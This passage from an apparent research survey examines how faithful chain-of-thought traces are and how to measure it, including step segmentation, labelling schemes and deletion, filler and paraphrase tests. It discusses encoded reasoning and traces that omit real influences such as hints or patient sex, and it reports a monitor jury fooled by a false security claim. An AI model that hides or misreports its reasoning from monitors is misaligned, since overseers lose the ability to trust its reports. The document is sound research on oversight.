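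Several papers classify single steps. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes true thinking from decorative thinking by a step's effect on the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) labels steps by whether the model has a confident guess yet and whether that guess matches its final answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) names five kinds of mismatch between the answer a model seems to favour internally and what its text has revealed.

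Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, work at the level of token positions. They divide the vocabulary into "scaffold", which in their main version is a list of 71 connectives plus formatting tokens, and "content", which is everything else. If s is the total probability of all scaffold tokens at a position, the model's probabilities there split into two parts:

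p = (s · pˢ, (1 − s) · pᶜ)

Here pˢ is the distribution over scaffold tokens, pᶜ is the distribution over content tokens, and each sums to 1. Before S4, for example, the model has some probability of writing a connective, a distribution over connectives such as "Wait" and "So", and a distribution over the words it could write instead. The scheme describes all three, whichever token the model writes.

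Scaffold text is not necessarily decorative, and Papamichalis and Ruane state that "content" doesn't imply that a token is substantive. They also found that, in one reasoning model, knowing which connective the model had written gave about 1.2 bits of information about the next content token. That is slightly more than the answer to a yes-or-no question gives when both answers are equally likely. The finding doesn't show that connectives affect the final answer.

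A classification at one level may not hold at another. A model that usually rationalises may work through a particular question properly. A trace may be necessary as a whole and still contain idle steps, and later passes may use only the 84 from a necessary step such as S2. Conversely, because S3 repeats the 84, deleting S2 alone might change nothing, even if the model would fail with both steps deleted.

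The table gives the nearest class in the grid in brackets.

| Scheme | What it classifies | Classes with a rough counterpart | Classes without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility to a monitor | Reasoning, as a monitor sees it | Visible but encoded (encoded) | Invisible; partly visible; visible but misleading |
| Legibility to a monitor | Something that affects the model's action | Post-hoc (decorative); illegible, tokens replaceable (filler computation); illegible, tokens matter (encoded); legible (faithful working) | None |
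| Lanham and colleagues | Ways a trace can fail | Post-hoc reasoning (decorative); test-time computation (filler computation); encoded reasoning (encoded) | None |
| Liu and colleagues | A model, over many questions | Post-hoc reasoning (decorative); internalised reasoning (filler computation); encoded reasoning (encoded) | None |
| *FaithCoT-Bench* | A whole trace | Post-hoc reasoning (decorative) | Spurious reasoning chains |
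| Zhao and colleagues | A step | Decorative thinking (decorative or filler computation); true thinking (encoded or faithful working) | None |
| Scalena and colleagues | A step | Epiphenomenal steps (decorative) | No-guess; mid-guess; final-guess |
| Li, Yang and colleagues | A mismatch at one or more steps | Confabulated steps (decorative) | Premature convergence; contradictory states; hidden reasoning; silent error correction |
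| Papamichalis and Ruane | A token position | None | Scaffold; content |

Even the matching classes correspond only loosely. Zhao and colleagues alter the numbers in a step but leave the step in place, so a step that helps only through the positions it occupies would count as decorative. Li, Yang and colleagues use "confabulated" only as a label for a pattern in time, and they acknowledge that such steps may contribute in ways their measure misses. Their five types also overlap, so one step can belong to several.

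### With and without a monitor

Levy and colleagues distinguish "reasoning tokens" from "reasoning text", which is those tokens as a reader understands them. The first two questions of the grid are only about the tokens. The third is also about their ordinary meaning, but not about whether a particular reader would spot an error or a threat. Schemes built around a monitor do include that test, so their verdicts depend partly on how good the monitor is.

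*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats faithfulness and monitorability as separate properties. Faithfulness is about how a trace relates to the computation behind it, while monitorability is about whether a given monitor can detect a given thing. In one experiment, a jury of three OpenAI models judged how well other models had analysed computer code for security flaws. The jury saw the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. For one of the models being judged, the jury's verdict agreed with the human verdict 42% of the time. Always answering "correct" would have agreed 53% of the time.

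In one case, the jury accepted a model's false claim that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. The functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character, so the flaw didn't exist. A more expert monitor would have rejected the analysis, but the model would still have produced the trace in the same way.

A monitor can also succeed without help from the trace. In a second experiment, a monitor correctly identified when a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer, but a simple rule that used only the final answer did equally well.

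### Two meanings of "unfaithful"

The word "unfaithful" is also confusing because researchers use it both for text that had no effect and for influences that the text leaves out. Barez and colleagues give examples of both. In one, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without comment, so it doesn't rely on the 16 in its trace. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a kind of remembered addition table with ordinary calculation. When asked how, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one, and didn't mention the table.

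The 16 is decorative in the grid. The addition table has no class because the grid sorts pieces of text, and the model never wrote the table.

The two meanings can lead to opposite classifications of the same trace. Zaman and Srivastava first applied the common measure they criticise, under which a trace fails if the model follows a planted hint without mentioning it. At least 80% of the traces that followed a hint failed. They then replaced the failed traces with three dots, which changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings and 60% of the time in one. A second common measure counts the traces whose replacement changed the answer as faithful. The results are compatible because the first measure detects that a trace left out the hint, while the second shows only that the answer depended on the trace.

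### Completeness is a question about the whole trace

Classifying every sentence doesn't reveal an omission such as the unmentioned answer key. Completeness therefore needs a separate test of the whole trace.

Under the scoring instructions in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), a grader gives one score for how easily a person can follow the trace and another for whether it contains all the reasoning the model needed. A trace in a language the reader doesn't know can get zero for the first and full marks for the second. But a grader who sees only the text can judge only whether the written reasoning is enough to reach the answer. If the model was also influenced by something it never mentioned, the grader may not be able to tell.

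Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, looked for such influences by changing the prompt. They gave models difficult medical cases with and without a particular detail, such as the patient's sex. Let p₁₁ be how often the model reaches the correct diagnosis after writing a trace when the detail is present, and p₀₁ how often it does so when the detail is absent. Then

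R = max(0, p₁₁ − p₀₁) / p₁₁

is the smallest share of the correct answers that the detail must have influenced. If a model is right 50% of the time with the detail and 40% without it, R is 0.2, so the detail influenced at least one correct answer in five. This assumes that adding the detail doesn't make the model more likely to reach the diagnosis by routes that ignore it. The method gives a rate for many answers and can't identify which ones the detail influenced.

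To rule out traces written after the fact, Bürger and colleagues kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a trace. Even then, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and another clinical detail at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence.

A model can need its trace for one part of a problem while something else affects the answer without going through the trace. In an example from the paper, a model has to convert laboratory values into familiar units in writing, but can take the patient's age into account in a single pass afterwards. The conversion would be faithful working, but the trace would be incomplete because it left out the effect of age. Bürger and colleagues also found omissions in a stricter test, designed for influences that the model can't process separately from the trace.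 They hypothesize that traces become reliable about an influence once the model has to spend enough consecutive passes mainly on it.

In a related warning about their own tests, Liu and colleagues note that a model with none of the three pathologies may still write traces that aren't perfectly faithful.

### Several classes in one trace

One trace can contain all four classes. For example, a model might need the 84 in S2 and the 75 in S3 and use both as ordinary numbers, which would make those steps faithful working. S4 would be filler computation if the model adds 75 and 9 at S4's positions whatever words appear there. S1 would be encoded if its exact wording helps but a paraphrase with the same meaning doesn't. S5 and S6 would be decorative if they change nothing.

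Zhao and colleagues found that traces often mix steps that strongly affect the answer with steps that have almost no effect. Their measure doesn't distinguish encoded text from faithful working, so it can't show whether traces also mix those two.

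## Dividing a trace into steps and labelling them

Measuring what share of a trace is decorative requires first deciding where each step begins and ends. The baker's trace has six steps only because the example puts each sentence on its own line. Someone else could reasonably divide the same text into one step, three, or several dozen.

### What makes a stretch of text one step

Researchers use at least four criteria, and each divides the baker's trace differently.

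| A step is | Steps in the baker's trace |
|---|---|
| A unit of form, such as a sentence or a paragraph | Six sentences, or one paragraph if the text runs on without breaks |
| Text with a single purpose | S1–S3 solve the problem, S4–S5 check the result, S6 gives the answer |
| One inference | S2 and S3 are one each, and S5 is one or two |
| Text that changes what the model would answer | Depends on the model, and could be S2 alone |

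A program can apply a rule about form without understanding the text, but the result depends on how the model lays out its writing. Dividing by purpose is closer to how a person follows a solution, but it takes judgment, since a reader might well treat S1 as a separate planning step. Counting inferences is also inexact. S5 adds 75 and 9 and then matches the sum to an earlier product, which could be one inference or two. S4 contains no inference, so it has to join a neighbouring step or be left out of the count.

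Cutting the trace where the model's answer changes ties the steps directly to the answer, but it can't reveal decorative steps, because every step contains a change by construction. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by first dividing a solution into chunks by purpose. It then has the model finish the solution several times from the start of a chunk and several times from its end, and compares the two success rates.

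### Tokens, sentences and blank lines

The smallest possible step is a single token. Dividing a trace into tokens takes no judgment, but a token such as "=" rarely expresses a thought, and each trace contains a great many tokens. The traces in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) that came from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 4,208 tokens or 144 sentences. An experiment that has to run once per step would need about 29 times as many runs by token as by sentence.

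Bogdan and colleagues split traces into sentences. They argue that a sentence is more coherent than a token and often matches a step that a language model would pick out, while a paragraph is more likely to combine several steps. Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, object that a step in a mathematical argument often takes several sentences. Each view is right for some texts. S2 is a complete step in one sentence, but S4 introduces a check that isn't carried out until S5.

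Many researchers split traces at blank lines instead, because reasoning models tend to leave one between thoughts. Belkhiter and colleagues reviewed the methods in use and found no consensus on what a step is. They chose blank lines because recent work uses them most. In their notation, y is the whole token sequence, r₀ and r_T are its start and end, and the points between them, r₁ to r_T₋₁, are the blank lines. Step i is the text between rᵢ₋₁ and rᵢ.

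Splitting a trace at blank lines, often called dividing it into paragraphs, can produce very short pieces. Belkhiter and colleagues counted about 95 steps per competition problem, averaging 34 tokens each, for the same DeepSeek model that Bogdan and colleagues used in *Thought Anchors*. The sentences in *Thought Anchors* averaged 29 tokens. The two papers used different selections of problems, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that this model leaves a blank line after almost every sentence.

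The blank lines can also fall in the wrong places. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, a small Qwen model simplifies one term of an equation. It writes "Similarly, for the second term, we have:", leaves a blank line, gives the formula, leaves another blank line, and continues this way. Cutting at blank lines splits the simplification into at least five pieces, several of which make no sense alone. The phrase ending in "we have:" would probably look decorative in a test, because the content is in the formula after it.

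Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, list more failures of this kind. A blank line can fall inside code, a multi-line derivation, or a list of cases. A model that uses single line breaks, or few breaks of any sort, may produce hardly any steps. Wang and colleagues needed numbered steps because they have several language models check a trace for errors, and the models must report where each error occurs. They cut only where a blank line follows a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark.

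That small change would fix much of the Qwen example, where three of the five pieces end in a colon. It wouldn't help with the baker's trace printed as one paragraph, which has no blank lines and would count as a single step. Wang and colleagues regard the rule as a stopgap until someone builds a specialised segmentation model. When they test their system on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 mathematical solutions in which people marked the faulty steps, they keep the boundaries that came with the data, because with new ones their results would no longer correspond to the human labels.

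### Markers and points of uncertainty

A researcher can also ask the model to mark its own steps as it writes, by inserting a special symbol at the start of each one. Belkhiter and colleagues consider this unreliable and wasteful. The symbols use extra tokens, and a model that never learned to use them may misplace them or make mistakes in the solution itself.

Xiong and colleagues addressed the reliability problem through training. They first had a language model divide existing solutions into chunks according to three rules. Each chunk must serve one clear objective, such as setting up an equation or doing a self-contained calculation. Its lines must follow one continuous train of thought. A new chunk must begin when the work enters a new phase, such as moving from solving to verifying. They then trained the original model on the divided solutions so that it learned to mark chunks as it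 wrote. They report that this didn't reduce the model's performance and that it produced far fewer steps than splitting at blank lines, which matters when each step needs many trial completions.

Training a model to mark the steps in its traces works well when the goal is to build a model that judges reasoning. It suits the study of an existing model less well, because the training changes the model being studied. The markers also add tokens, so a trace with them may not work in quite the same way as one without.

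Other methods look for points where the model is uncertain how to go on. The usual measure is entropy. If p(i) is the probability of token i at some position, the entropy there is

H = −Σᵢ p(i) log p(i)

Entropy is close to zero when one next token is almost certain and high when many are plausible. After "84 − 9 =", a competent model's next token is easy to predict, so the entropy should be low. After S3, the model might write a conclusion, a check or a remark, so the entropy should be higher, and a cut there seems natural.

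High entropy shows that the text could have continued differently, but many of those differences are only matters of phrasing, such as different ways to write the same equation. Uncertainty can therefore arise in the middle of a step, and Belkhiter and colleagues report that an entropy-based method often split steps between equations. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which companies don't always release.

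### Having a second model make the cuts

A capable language model can divide a finished trace by meaning, for example by keeping "we have:" with the formula that follows. Wang and colleagues decided against this because the model may place the boundaries differently each time it divides the same long trace, and it may alter the text while copying it out.

Altered text is a serious problem for the study of traces. If the second model tidies an equation or leaves out a stray "Wait", later experiments test words that the first model never wrote. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 divide traces under a strict condition. If t is the original trace and s₁, …, s_N are the pieces, then

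s₁ ⊕ s₂ ⊕ … ⊕ s_N = t

where ⊕ again means appending. Every character must appear in exactly one piece, in the original order and without corrections. A program can check this immediately. Pardinas and colleagues also instruct GPT-5.4 to continue past the first final answer and to keep a last sentence that breaks off in the middle. Both instructions matter for counting decorative steps, since a divider that stopped at the first answer would leave out all the rechecking that follows.

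The condition keeps the text intact but doesn't determine where to divide it. A division between the 8 and the 4 in "84" would also meet the condition. Pardinas and colleagues let GPT-5.4 determine the size of the steps.

Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems*, use a language model to decide where steps begin without letting it rewrite the trace. A program first cuts the trace into fragments at line breaks and wherever a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark comes before a space, so a decimal such as 3.5 stays whole. The program then gives the model one fragment at a time, and after each one the model generates a single token that indicates whether to begin a new step or continue the current one. The program assembles the steps from the original fragments, so joining the steps always reproduces the trace exactly.

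The procedure takes little compute, because each decision is a single token, and it prevents the copying errors that Wang and colleagues worried about. It also gives the same result each time if the model and its instructions stay the same, because the model always picks its most probable token. A different model might cut the trace in other places. The instructions favour small steps, because they describe most sentences as steps in their own right and require a cut in every doubtful case. The model can join fragments but not split them, so S5 would remain one step even if a reader saw two inferences in it.

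The best method depends on the study. If researchers want to delete or rewrite steps and see how the answer changes, the pieces must rejoin exactly and should make sense alone, which favours the fragment method. A fixed rule that anyone can repeat sometimes cuts in the wrong place, but it may still be worth using to compare many models with limited resources.

### Labels for what a step appears to do

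After dividing a trace, researchers often label each piece by its role. Bogdan and colleagues use eight categories, which they developed from a framework by Constantin Venhoff and colleagues. Venhoff's group had studied, among other things, whether a sentence introduces new information or draws a conclusion from information already there. The table shows the eight categories applied to the baker's trace, with the closest category for each in the scheme that Pardinas and colleagues use.

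| Category in *Thought Anchors* | What the sentence appears to do | Baker's trace | Closest category in *Apriel-Reasoner* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | Reads or rephrases the question | None | Problem setup |
| Plan generation | States or chooses a plan | S1 | Subgoal setting |
| Fact retrieval | Recalls a fact or formula without calculating | None | None |
| Active computation | Calculates or manipulates expressions | S2, S3 | Forward reasoning |
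| Uncertainty management | Expresses doubt, reconsiders, turns back | S4 | Backtracking |
| Result consolidation | Gathers or summarises results | None | Non-productive, if it only repeats |
| Self-checking | Verifies earlier work | S4, S5 | Verification |
| Final answer emission | States the final answer | S6 | Final answer |

S4 appears twice because "Wait" expresses doubt while "let me check that" announces a check. Bogdan and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the sentences, and it could give a sentence several labels, or "unknown" if no category fitted. In their 20 traces, 32.7% of sentences were active computation, the most common category, and 20.1% recalled facts. Another 15.5% stated or chose a plan, and 14.0% dealt with uncertainty. Only 0.7% stated the final answer.

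Pardinas and colleagues also have eight categories, but they allow only one per step. Four are verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining, which means working back from the goal to what must be true first. These come from work by Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues on habits that help models improve. The other four cover the rest of the trace. One is forward reasoning, which includes both ordinary calculation and deduction, so this scheme can't show how much of a trace is recalled facts. Another is for non-productive steps, which repeat an established result or comment on the work without adding to it.

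*TRACES* derives its 13 step types from the traces themselves. Belkhiter and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, nearly 7,000 steps from 100 traces and let it invent its own labels. It produced 162 different labels for one reasoning model's steps and 179 for the other's, which the researchers then merged by hand. The resulting types include definition recall, formula substitution, exploration and verification. Another type, "self-talk", covers plans of action, comparisons of options and reflections, which Bogdan and colleagues would put in separate categories.

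Belkhiter and colleagues defend using 13 step types by citing a later paper from Venhoff's group, which grouped steps by the model's internal activity instead of its words and found that 10 to 20 categories described them reasonably well. This supports having roughly 13 types, but it doesn't show that the types drawn from the text match the groups found inside the network.

A scheme can also grade steps instead of describing them. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to label each step of a correct solution as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversion or an error. *Thought Anchors* would label S5 self-checking, but the model in *SCOPE-RL* might label it useful because it confirms the result, or redundant because the result was already correct.

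### How well labellers agree

Belkhiter and colleagues tested how consistently models apply their 13 types. They took 1,000 steps and had each of four language models label every step several times. To measure agreement they used kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of steps on which the labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

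GPT-4o-mini's labels were fairly consistent across five runs, with a kappa of 0.780. Its agreement with the larger GPT-4o was 0.601, and with two models from other developers it was 0.457 and 0.392. The comparisons between models used each model's most frequent label for a step, so the differences are not just random variation between runs. If two labellers would agree on 20% of steps by chance, a kappa of 0.601 would mean that they label about 32% of steps differently.

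Belkhiter and colleagues take the higher agreement between the two OpenAI models as a sign that stronger models label more reliably, but the agreement could also come from similar training at the same company. They did not have people label the steps, and they acknowledge that agreement among models only partly confirms that the labels match human interpretation.

They also merged GPT-4o-mini's labels into three groups (steps that build the answer, steps that evaluate it, and everything else) and trained a small text classifier to reproduce them. It scored between 0.76 and 0.88 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure when tested on models or problem sets outside its training data. This shows that the three groups are easy to recognise from the text, but not that GPT-4o-mini's labels were right, because the classifier learned from them.

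### The baker's trace divided in two ways

Suppose, as in the first section, that the model gives 75 a probability of 0.55 from the question alone, 0.60 after S1, 0.97 after S2 and 0.99 from S3 onwards. A step counts as decorative here if it changes this probability by less than 0.10. The rows of the table differ only in how the text is cut into steps.

| Division | Change in the probability of 75 | Decorative steps |
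|---|---|---|
| By sentence | S1 +0.05, S2 +0.37, S3 +0.02, S4 to S6 none | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| By purpose | S1–S3 +0.44, S4–S5 none, S6 none | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| No cuts | S1–S6 +0.44 | 0 of 1 (0%) |

The decorative share of the trace still depends on how the trace is divided, even when it is measured by length instead of by number of steps. If each word, number and symbol counts as one unit, the trace has 38 units. Dividing by sentence makes 33 of them (87%) decorative, while dividing by purpose makes 20 (53%) decorative, because it puts S1 and S3 in the same step as S2, which is not decorative.

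The labels also depend on how the trace is divided. Dividing it by sentence gives one plan, two calculations, an expression of doubt, a check and an answer. Dividing it by purpose, with one label per step, gives a calculation, a check and an answer, so the plan in S1 is no longer counted even though the text is the same.

A little algebra explains why the size of the steps has this effect. Let Pᵢ be the probability of 75 after sentence i. If a step runs from sentence a + 1 to sentence b, its total change is

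P_b − P_a = (Pₐ₊₁ − Pₐ) + … + (P_b − P_b₋₁)

Small changes within a step can therefore add up. Three sentences that each add 0.05 are decorative on their own, but as one step they add 0.15 and pass the threshold. Changes can also cancel out. Suppose S3 had wrongly given 73 and lowered the probability of 75 from 0.97 to 0.40, and the check in S5 had then raised it to 0.99. Both sentences would have large effects, but S3 to S5 as one step would change the probability by only 0.02 and look decorative.

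The cut also decides whether a deletion test removes S2 alone or takes the copy of the 84 in S3 with it.

Published results can depend on step size in the same way. Pardinas and colleagues compared a model before and after reinforcement learning and found about the same number of steps per trace, but around 35% fewer tokens per step in correct answers. They conclude that training taught the model to express each step more concisely. But if GPT-5.4 tends to divide any solution to a given problem into a similar number of steps, shorter traces would automatically have shorter steps. Cutting the same traces every 50 tokens would have given fewer steps after training, all of equal length, which would suggest that the model had learned to leave steps out. Their conclusion may well be correct, but a second method of division would make the case stronger.

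In *SCOPE-RL*, the division into steps affects what a model learns. Training rewards a correct solution partly for its share of useful steps, and the judge that grades the steps also determines how many there are. The reward falls slightly as the number of steps rises, so the same solution can receive a lower reward if the judge divides it into more steps.

Aichberger and colleagues use steps to decide which part of a failed solution to replace. They give step j the score

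u(sʲ) = −(1/j) Σ log p(token)

where the sum runs over the tokens in the step and p is the probability the model gave each one. Unlikely tokens raise the score, and dividing by j favours early steps. A long step also tends to score higher because it has more terms in the sum, and joining two early steps lowers the number j of every later one. The score was still useful in practice. Among 125 problems where replacing a step sometimes worked, it placed the first successful replacement just under fourth on average, compared with nearly seventh for a random order.

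Repeating an analysis with different step boundaries helps guard against results that depend on where the trace was divided. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (Gwak, Son and Kim, 2025) divided traces at blank lines and averaged the entropy of the tokens in each step. In traces that reached a correct answer, the averages tended to change smoothly from one step to the next but varied considerably over the whole trace. The paper reports that its findings hold under other ways of dividing the text, so the pattern is unlikely to come from the placement of blank lines.

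### What a label says about effect

A label such as "self-checking" describes how a step reads. Pardinas and colleagues tell GPT-5.4 to recognise verification partly by phrases such as "check" and "let's verify", and S4 contains one of those words. The labeller sees only the text, not the network processing it, so the label does not establish whether the model checks anything at S4 or whether its answer would change without S4. The small classifier in *TRACES* also had only text to work with, so its success shows that these labels depend largely on the text.

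Bogdan and colleagues report that probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states, can distinguish the paper's sentence categories with high accuracy. That accuracy doesn't necessarily show that a sentence influences the answer. The model computes those states from the sentence's words, so a probe could succeed just by detecting "check" or "wait".

Steps with the same label can also have different effects. Belkhiter and colleagues stopped models early once the ratio of checks and conclusions to restatements and recalled definitions passed a chosen limit. On standard benchmarks, this saved 20–50% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy, so most of the omitted text was probably unnecessary. On BeyondAIME, a harder set of competition problems, accuracy fell by 4–14%. Stopping early removes everything that would have followed, including new attempts at a solution,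 so missing checks don't account for all of the loss. But the loss does show that useful reasoning can still come after text labelled as checking.

The label "non-productive" is even easier to misread, because it sounds like a measured effect. Pardinas and colleagues found that these steps fell from 21.4% to 14.2% of all steps after training, while accuracy rose. This is consistent with the model having wasted steps before, but they say the figures don't establish a cause. A step that only repeats "84" adds nothing for a reader, but its extra tokens could still help the model.

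Bogdan and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to list the earlier sentences that each sentence uses. That list too is a judgment based on reading the trace, and people did little better than chance on a similar task in a study by Levy and colleagues. Bogdan and colleagues had to intervene in the traces to find out which sentences influenced the answer, and even then the categories that seemed to matter most depended on how they measured influence.

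## Testing a whole trace: removing, replacing and rewording it

The simplest way to test whether a trace matters is to remove it and compare the answers. This doesn't require deciding where one step ends and the next begins, because the trace is kept or removed as a whole. If a model answers the baker's problem equally well with and without S1 to S6, it didn't need them.

Lanham and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 with a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 traces for each question, most of them three to six sentences long. The traces helped most on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, where accuracy rose from 28% to 43%. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses a sensible continuation of a text, accuracy fell from 71% to 66%.

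The change in accuracy measures only the net effect of the traces, so it can miss much of what they do. If traces correct 20 answers out of 100 and spoil 19, accuracy rises by one point even though at least 39 answers changed. Something similar may have happened on LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam. Accuracy rose by only one point, but further tests showed that the model's answers depended on the trace more for LogiQA than for any other question set except AQuA.

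### Cutting, corrupting, padding and rewording

Those further tests are the source of most later ones. In early answering, Lanham and colleagues cut the trace after each sentence, forced an answer, and checked whether it matched the answer after the full trace. If m(f) is the share of answers that match when the model has seen a fraction f of the trace, the area over the curve is

AOC = ∫₀¹ (1 − m(f)) df

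An AOC of 0 means that the answers matched at every cut, so the traces didn't change them. Higher values mean that more of the answers still depended on text after the cut.

To test the effect of mistakes, Lanham and colleagues had a second model write a false version of one sentence and had the original model continue the trace from there. They then counted how often the final answer stayed the same, and calculated an AOC in the same way.

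| Question set | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | AOC, early answering | AOC, added mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
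| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The question sets rank in almost the same order on both tests. Mistakes had the larger effect on every set, perhaps because a false sentence can mislead a model that would have answered correctly with no trace.

Multiple-choice questions can also hide an effect. In one example, a false figure led the model to 6%, which wasn't among the options, and it chose 4.67%. If it had chosen 7.2%, which is slightly closer to 6% and is the correct answer, the test would have recorded no change, even though the model had followed the mistake.

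The other two tests checked whether a trace helps for reasons other than the meaning of its text. Lanham and colleagues replaced the trace with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest trace for that question. Accuracy didn't rise on any question set and fell slightly on some, so extra positions alone didn't help this model, though they do help some newer models.

In the rewording test, a language model paraphrased the opening sentences of a trace without seeing the question, and the original model wrote the rest. Lanham and colleagues didn't paraphrase whole traces because the last sentences nearly always state the answer, which a paraphrase would keep. Accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that the exact wording carried little hidden information.

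Lanham and colleagues couldn't independently observe the model's internal reasoning, so they couldn't tell whether they had tested every way a trace might misrepresent it, or how much weight to give each test.

### Later versions of these tests

Researchers still use early answering and filler as measures of faithfulness. The filler test has changed, however. Zaman and Srivastava replace the whole trace with a single set of three dots, because they had found that repeated filler gives less reliable measurements. If ŷ is the answer after the original trace and ŷ′ the answer after the dots, the score is

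F = 1 if ŷ′ ≠ ŷ, and 0 otherwise

where 1 counts as faithful. This version is closer to removing the trace than to padding it, because it takes away nearly all the positions along with the words. Suppose a model uses a trace only for the extra processing at its positions. With three dots in place of the trace, its answer may change, and the trace would count as faithful although its words didn't matter.

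Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, add two swaps. One replaces the trace with a trace that argues for a different answer, to see whether the model follows it. The other keeps the trace and replaces the question. They define a trace as faithful if

p(y | z, x) = p(y | x)

where z is the question, x the trace and y the answer. In other words, once the trace is there, the question should have no further influence on the answer.

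That definition is demanding. Suppose the experimenter keeps the baker's trace but changes the question to 8 trays. A model that relies only on the trace will answer 75. Given the mismatch, 87 is a sensible answer, but this test would count it as evidence of a shortcut around the trace.

### Three faults and three scores

Liu and colleagues compute three scores by removing, replacing and rewording a trace. Each score is meant to reveal one of their pathologies: post-hoc reasoning, internalised reasoning (called filler computation in the earlier grid) and encoded reasoning.

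The procedure starts with the model writing a trace and an answer A to a question Q. A is whatever the model answers, right or wrong. Its probability after the original trace is

p_orig = P(A | Q, trace)

The experimenter then changes the trace and measures the probability of the same answer again.

- For Necessity, the experimenter removes the trace and adds an instruction not to think, which gives p_nec.
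- For Substantivity, a trace about an unrelated task, with the same number of tokens, takes the place of the original. The prompt also tells the model to write about that other task. This gives p_sub.
- For Paraphrasability, GPT-4o-mini rewrites the trace in different words with the same meaning and about the same length, which gives p_para.

The formulas are

Necessity = (log p_orig − log p_nec) / −(log p_orig + log p_nec)

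Substantivity = (log p_orig − log p_sub) / −(log p_orig + log p_sub)

Paraphrasability = (log p_para − log p_orig) / −(log p_para + log p_orig)

All three lie between −1 and 1. The first two are positive when the change makes the answer less likely. Paraphrasability has its terms reversed, so it is negative when rewording makes the answer less likely.

The scores correspond, in this order, to the three questions of the grid. Liu and colleagues expect each kind of trace to produce a different pattern of scores.

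| Trace | Necessity | Substantivity | Paraphrasability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Positive | Positive | Near 0 |
| Post-hoc | Near 0 | No prediction | No prediction |
| Internalised | Positive | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Encoded | Positive | Positive | Negative |

### Calculating Necessity by hand

The formula is easier to follow with a = −log p_orig and b = −log p_nec. Both are positive, and each gets smaller as the answer becomes more certain. Then

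Necessity = (b − a) / (b + a)

Suppose the model gives the answer 75 a probability of 0.95 with the trace and 0.10 without it. With natural logarithms, a = 0.051 and b = 2.303, so Necessity is 2.251 / 2.354, or about 0.96. A high score seems right here, because the trace turns an unlikely answer into a nearly certain one.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.90. Then a = 0.010 and b = 0.105, and the score is 0.0953 / 0.1154, or about 0.83. The score is high even though the trace raised the probability by only 0.09 and the model would have given the same answer 90% of the time without it. The table gives more cases.

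| Probability without trace | Probability with trace | Difference | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.82 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The score depends only on the ratio of b to a. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 scores almost the same as going from 0.99 to 0.999, because each brings the logarithm about ten times closer to zero. Going from 0.50 to 0.59 adds the same 0.09 as going from 0.90 to 0.99, but it brings the logarithm only about a quarter of the way to zero.

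A cutoff of 0.8 would therefore classify the trace in the third row as necessary, though it made almost no practical difference, and exclude the one in the fourth, which made the answer five times as likely. Small measurement errors also change the score substantially when the probabilities are close to 1. If the true probability is 0.990 in both conditions but one is measured as 0.995, the score changes from 0 to 0.33 or −0.33, depending on which condition has the error.

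High values of p_orig are probably common, because traces usually end by stating the answer. After "So the answer is 75", the model only has to copy the number, so a is close to zero and almost any uncertainty without the trace produces a high score. A threshold on Necessity alone is therefore unsafe, and it makes more sense to report both probabilities and require a minimum difference between them, such as 0.10.

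### Models trained to have each fault

Liu and colleagues compare a model's scores with those of a healthy baseline rather than with a fixed threshold. They use Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. A large d means the two sets of scores overlap little.

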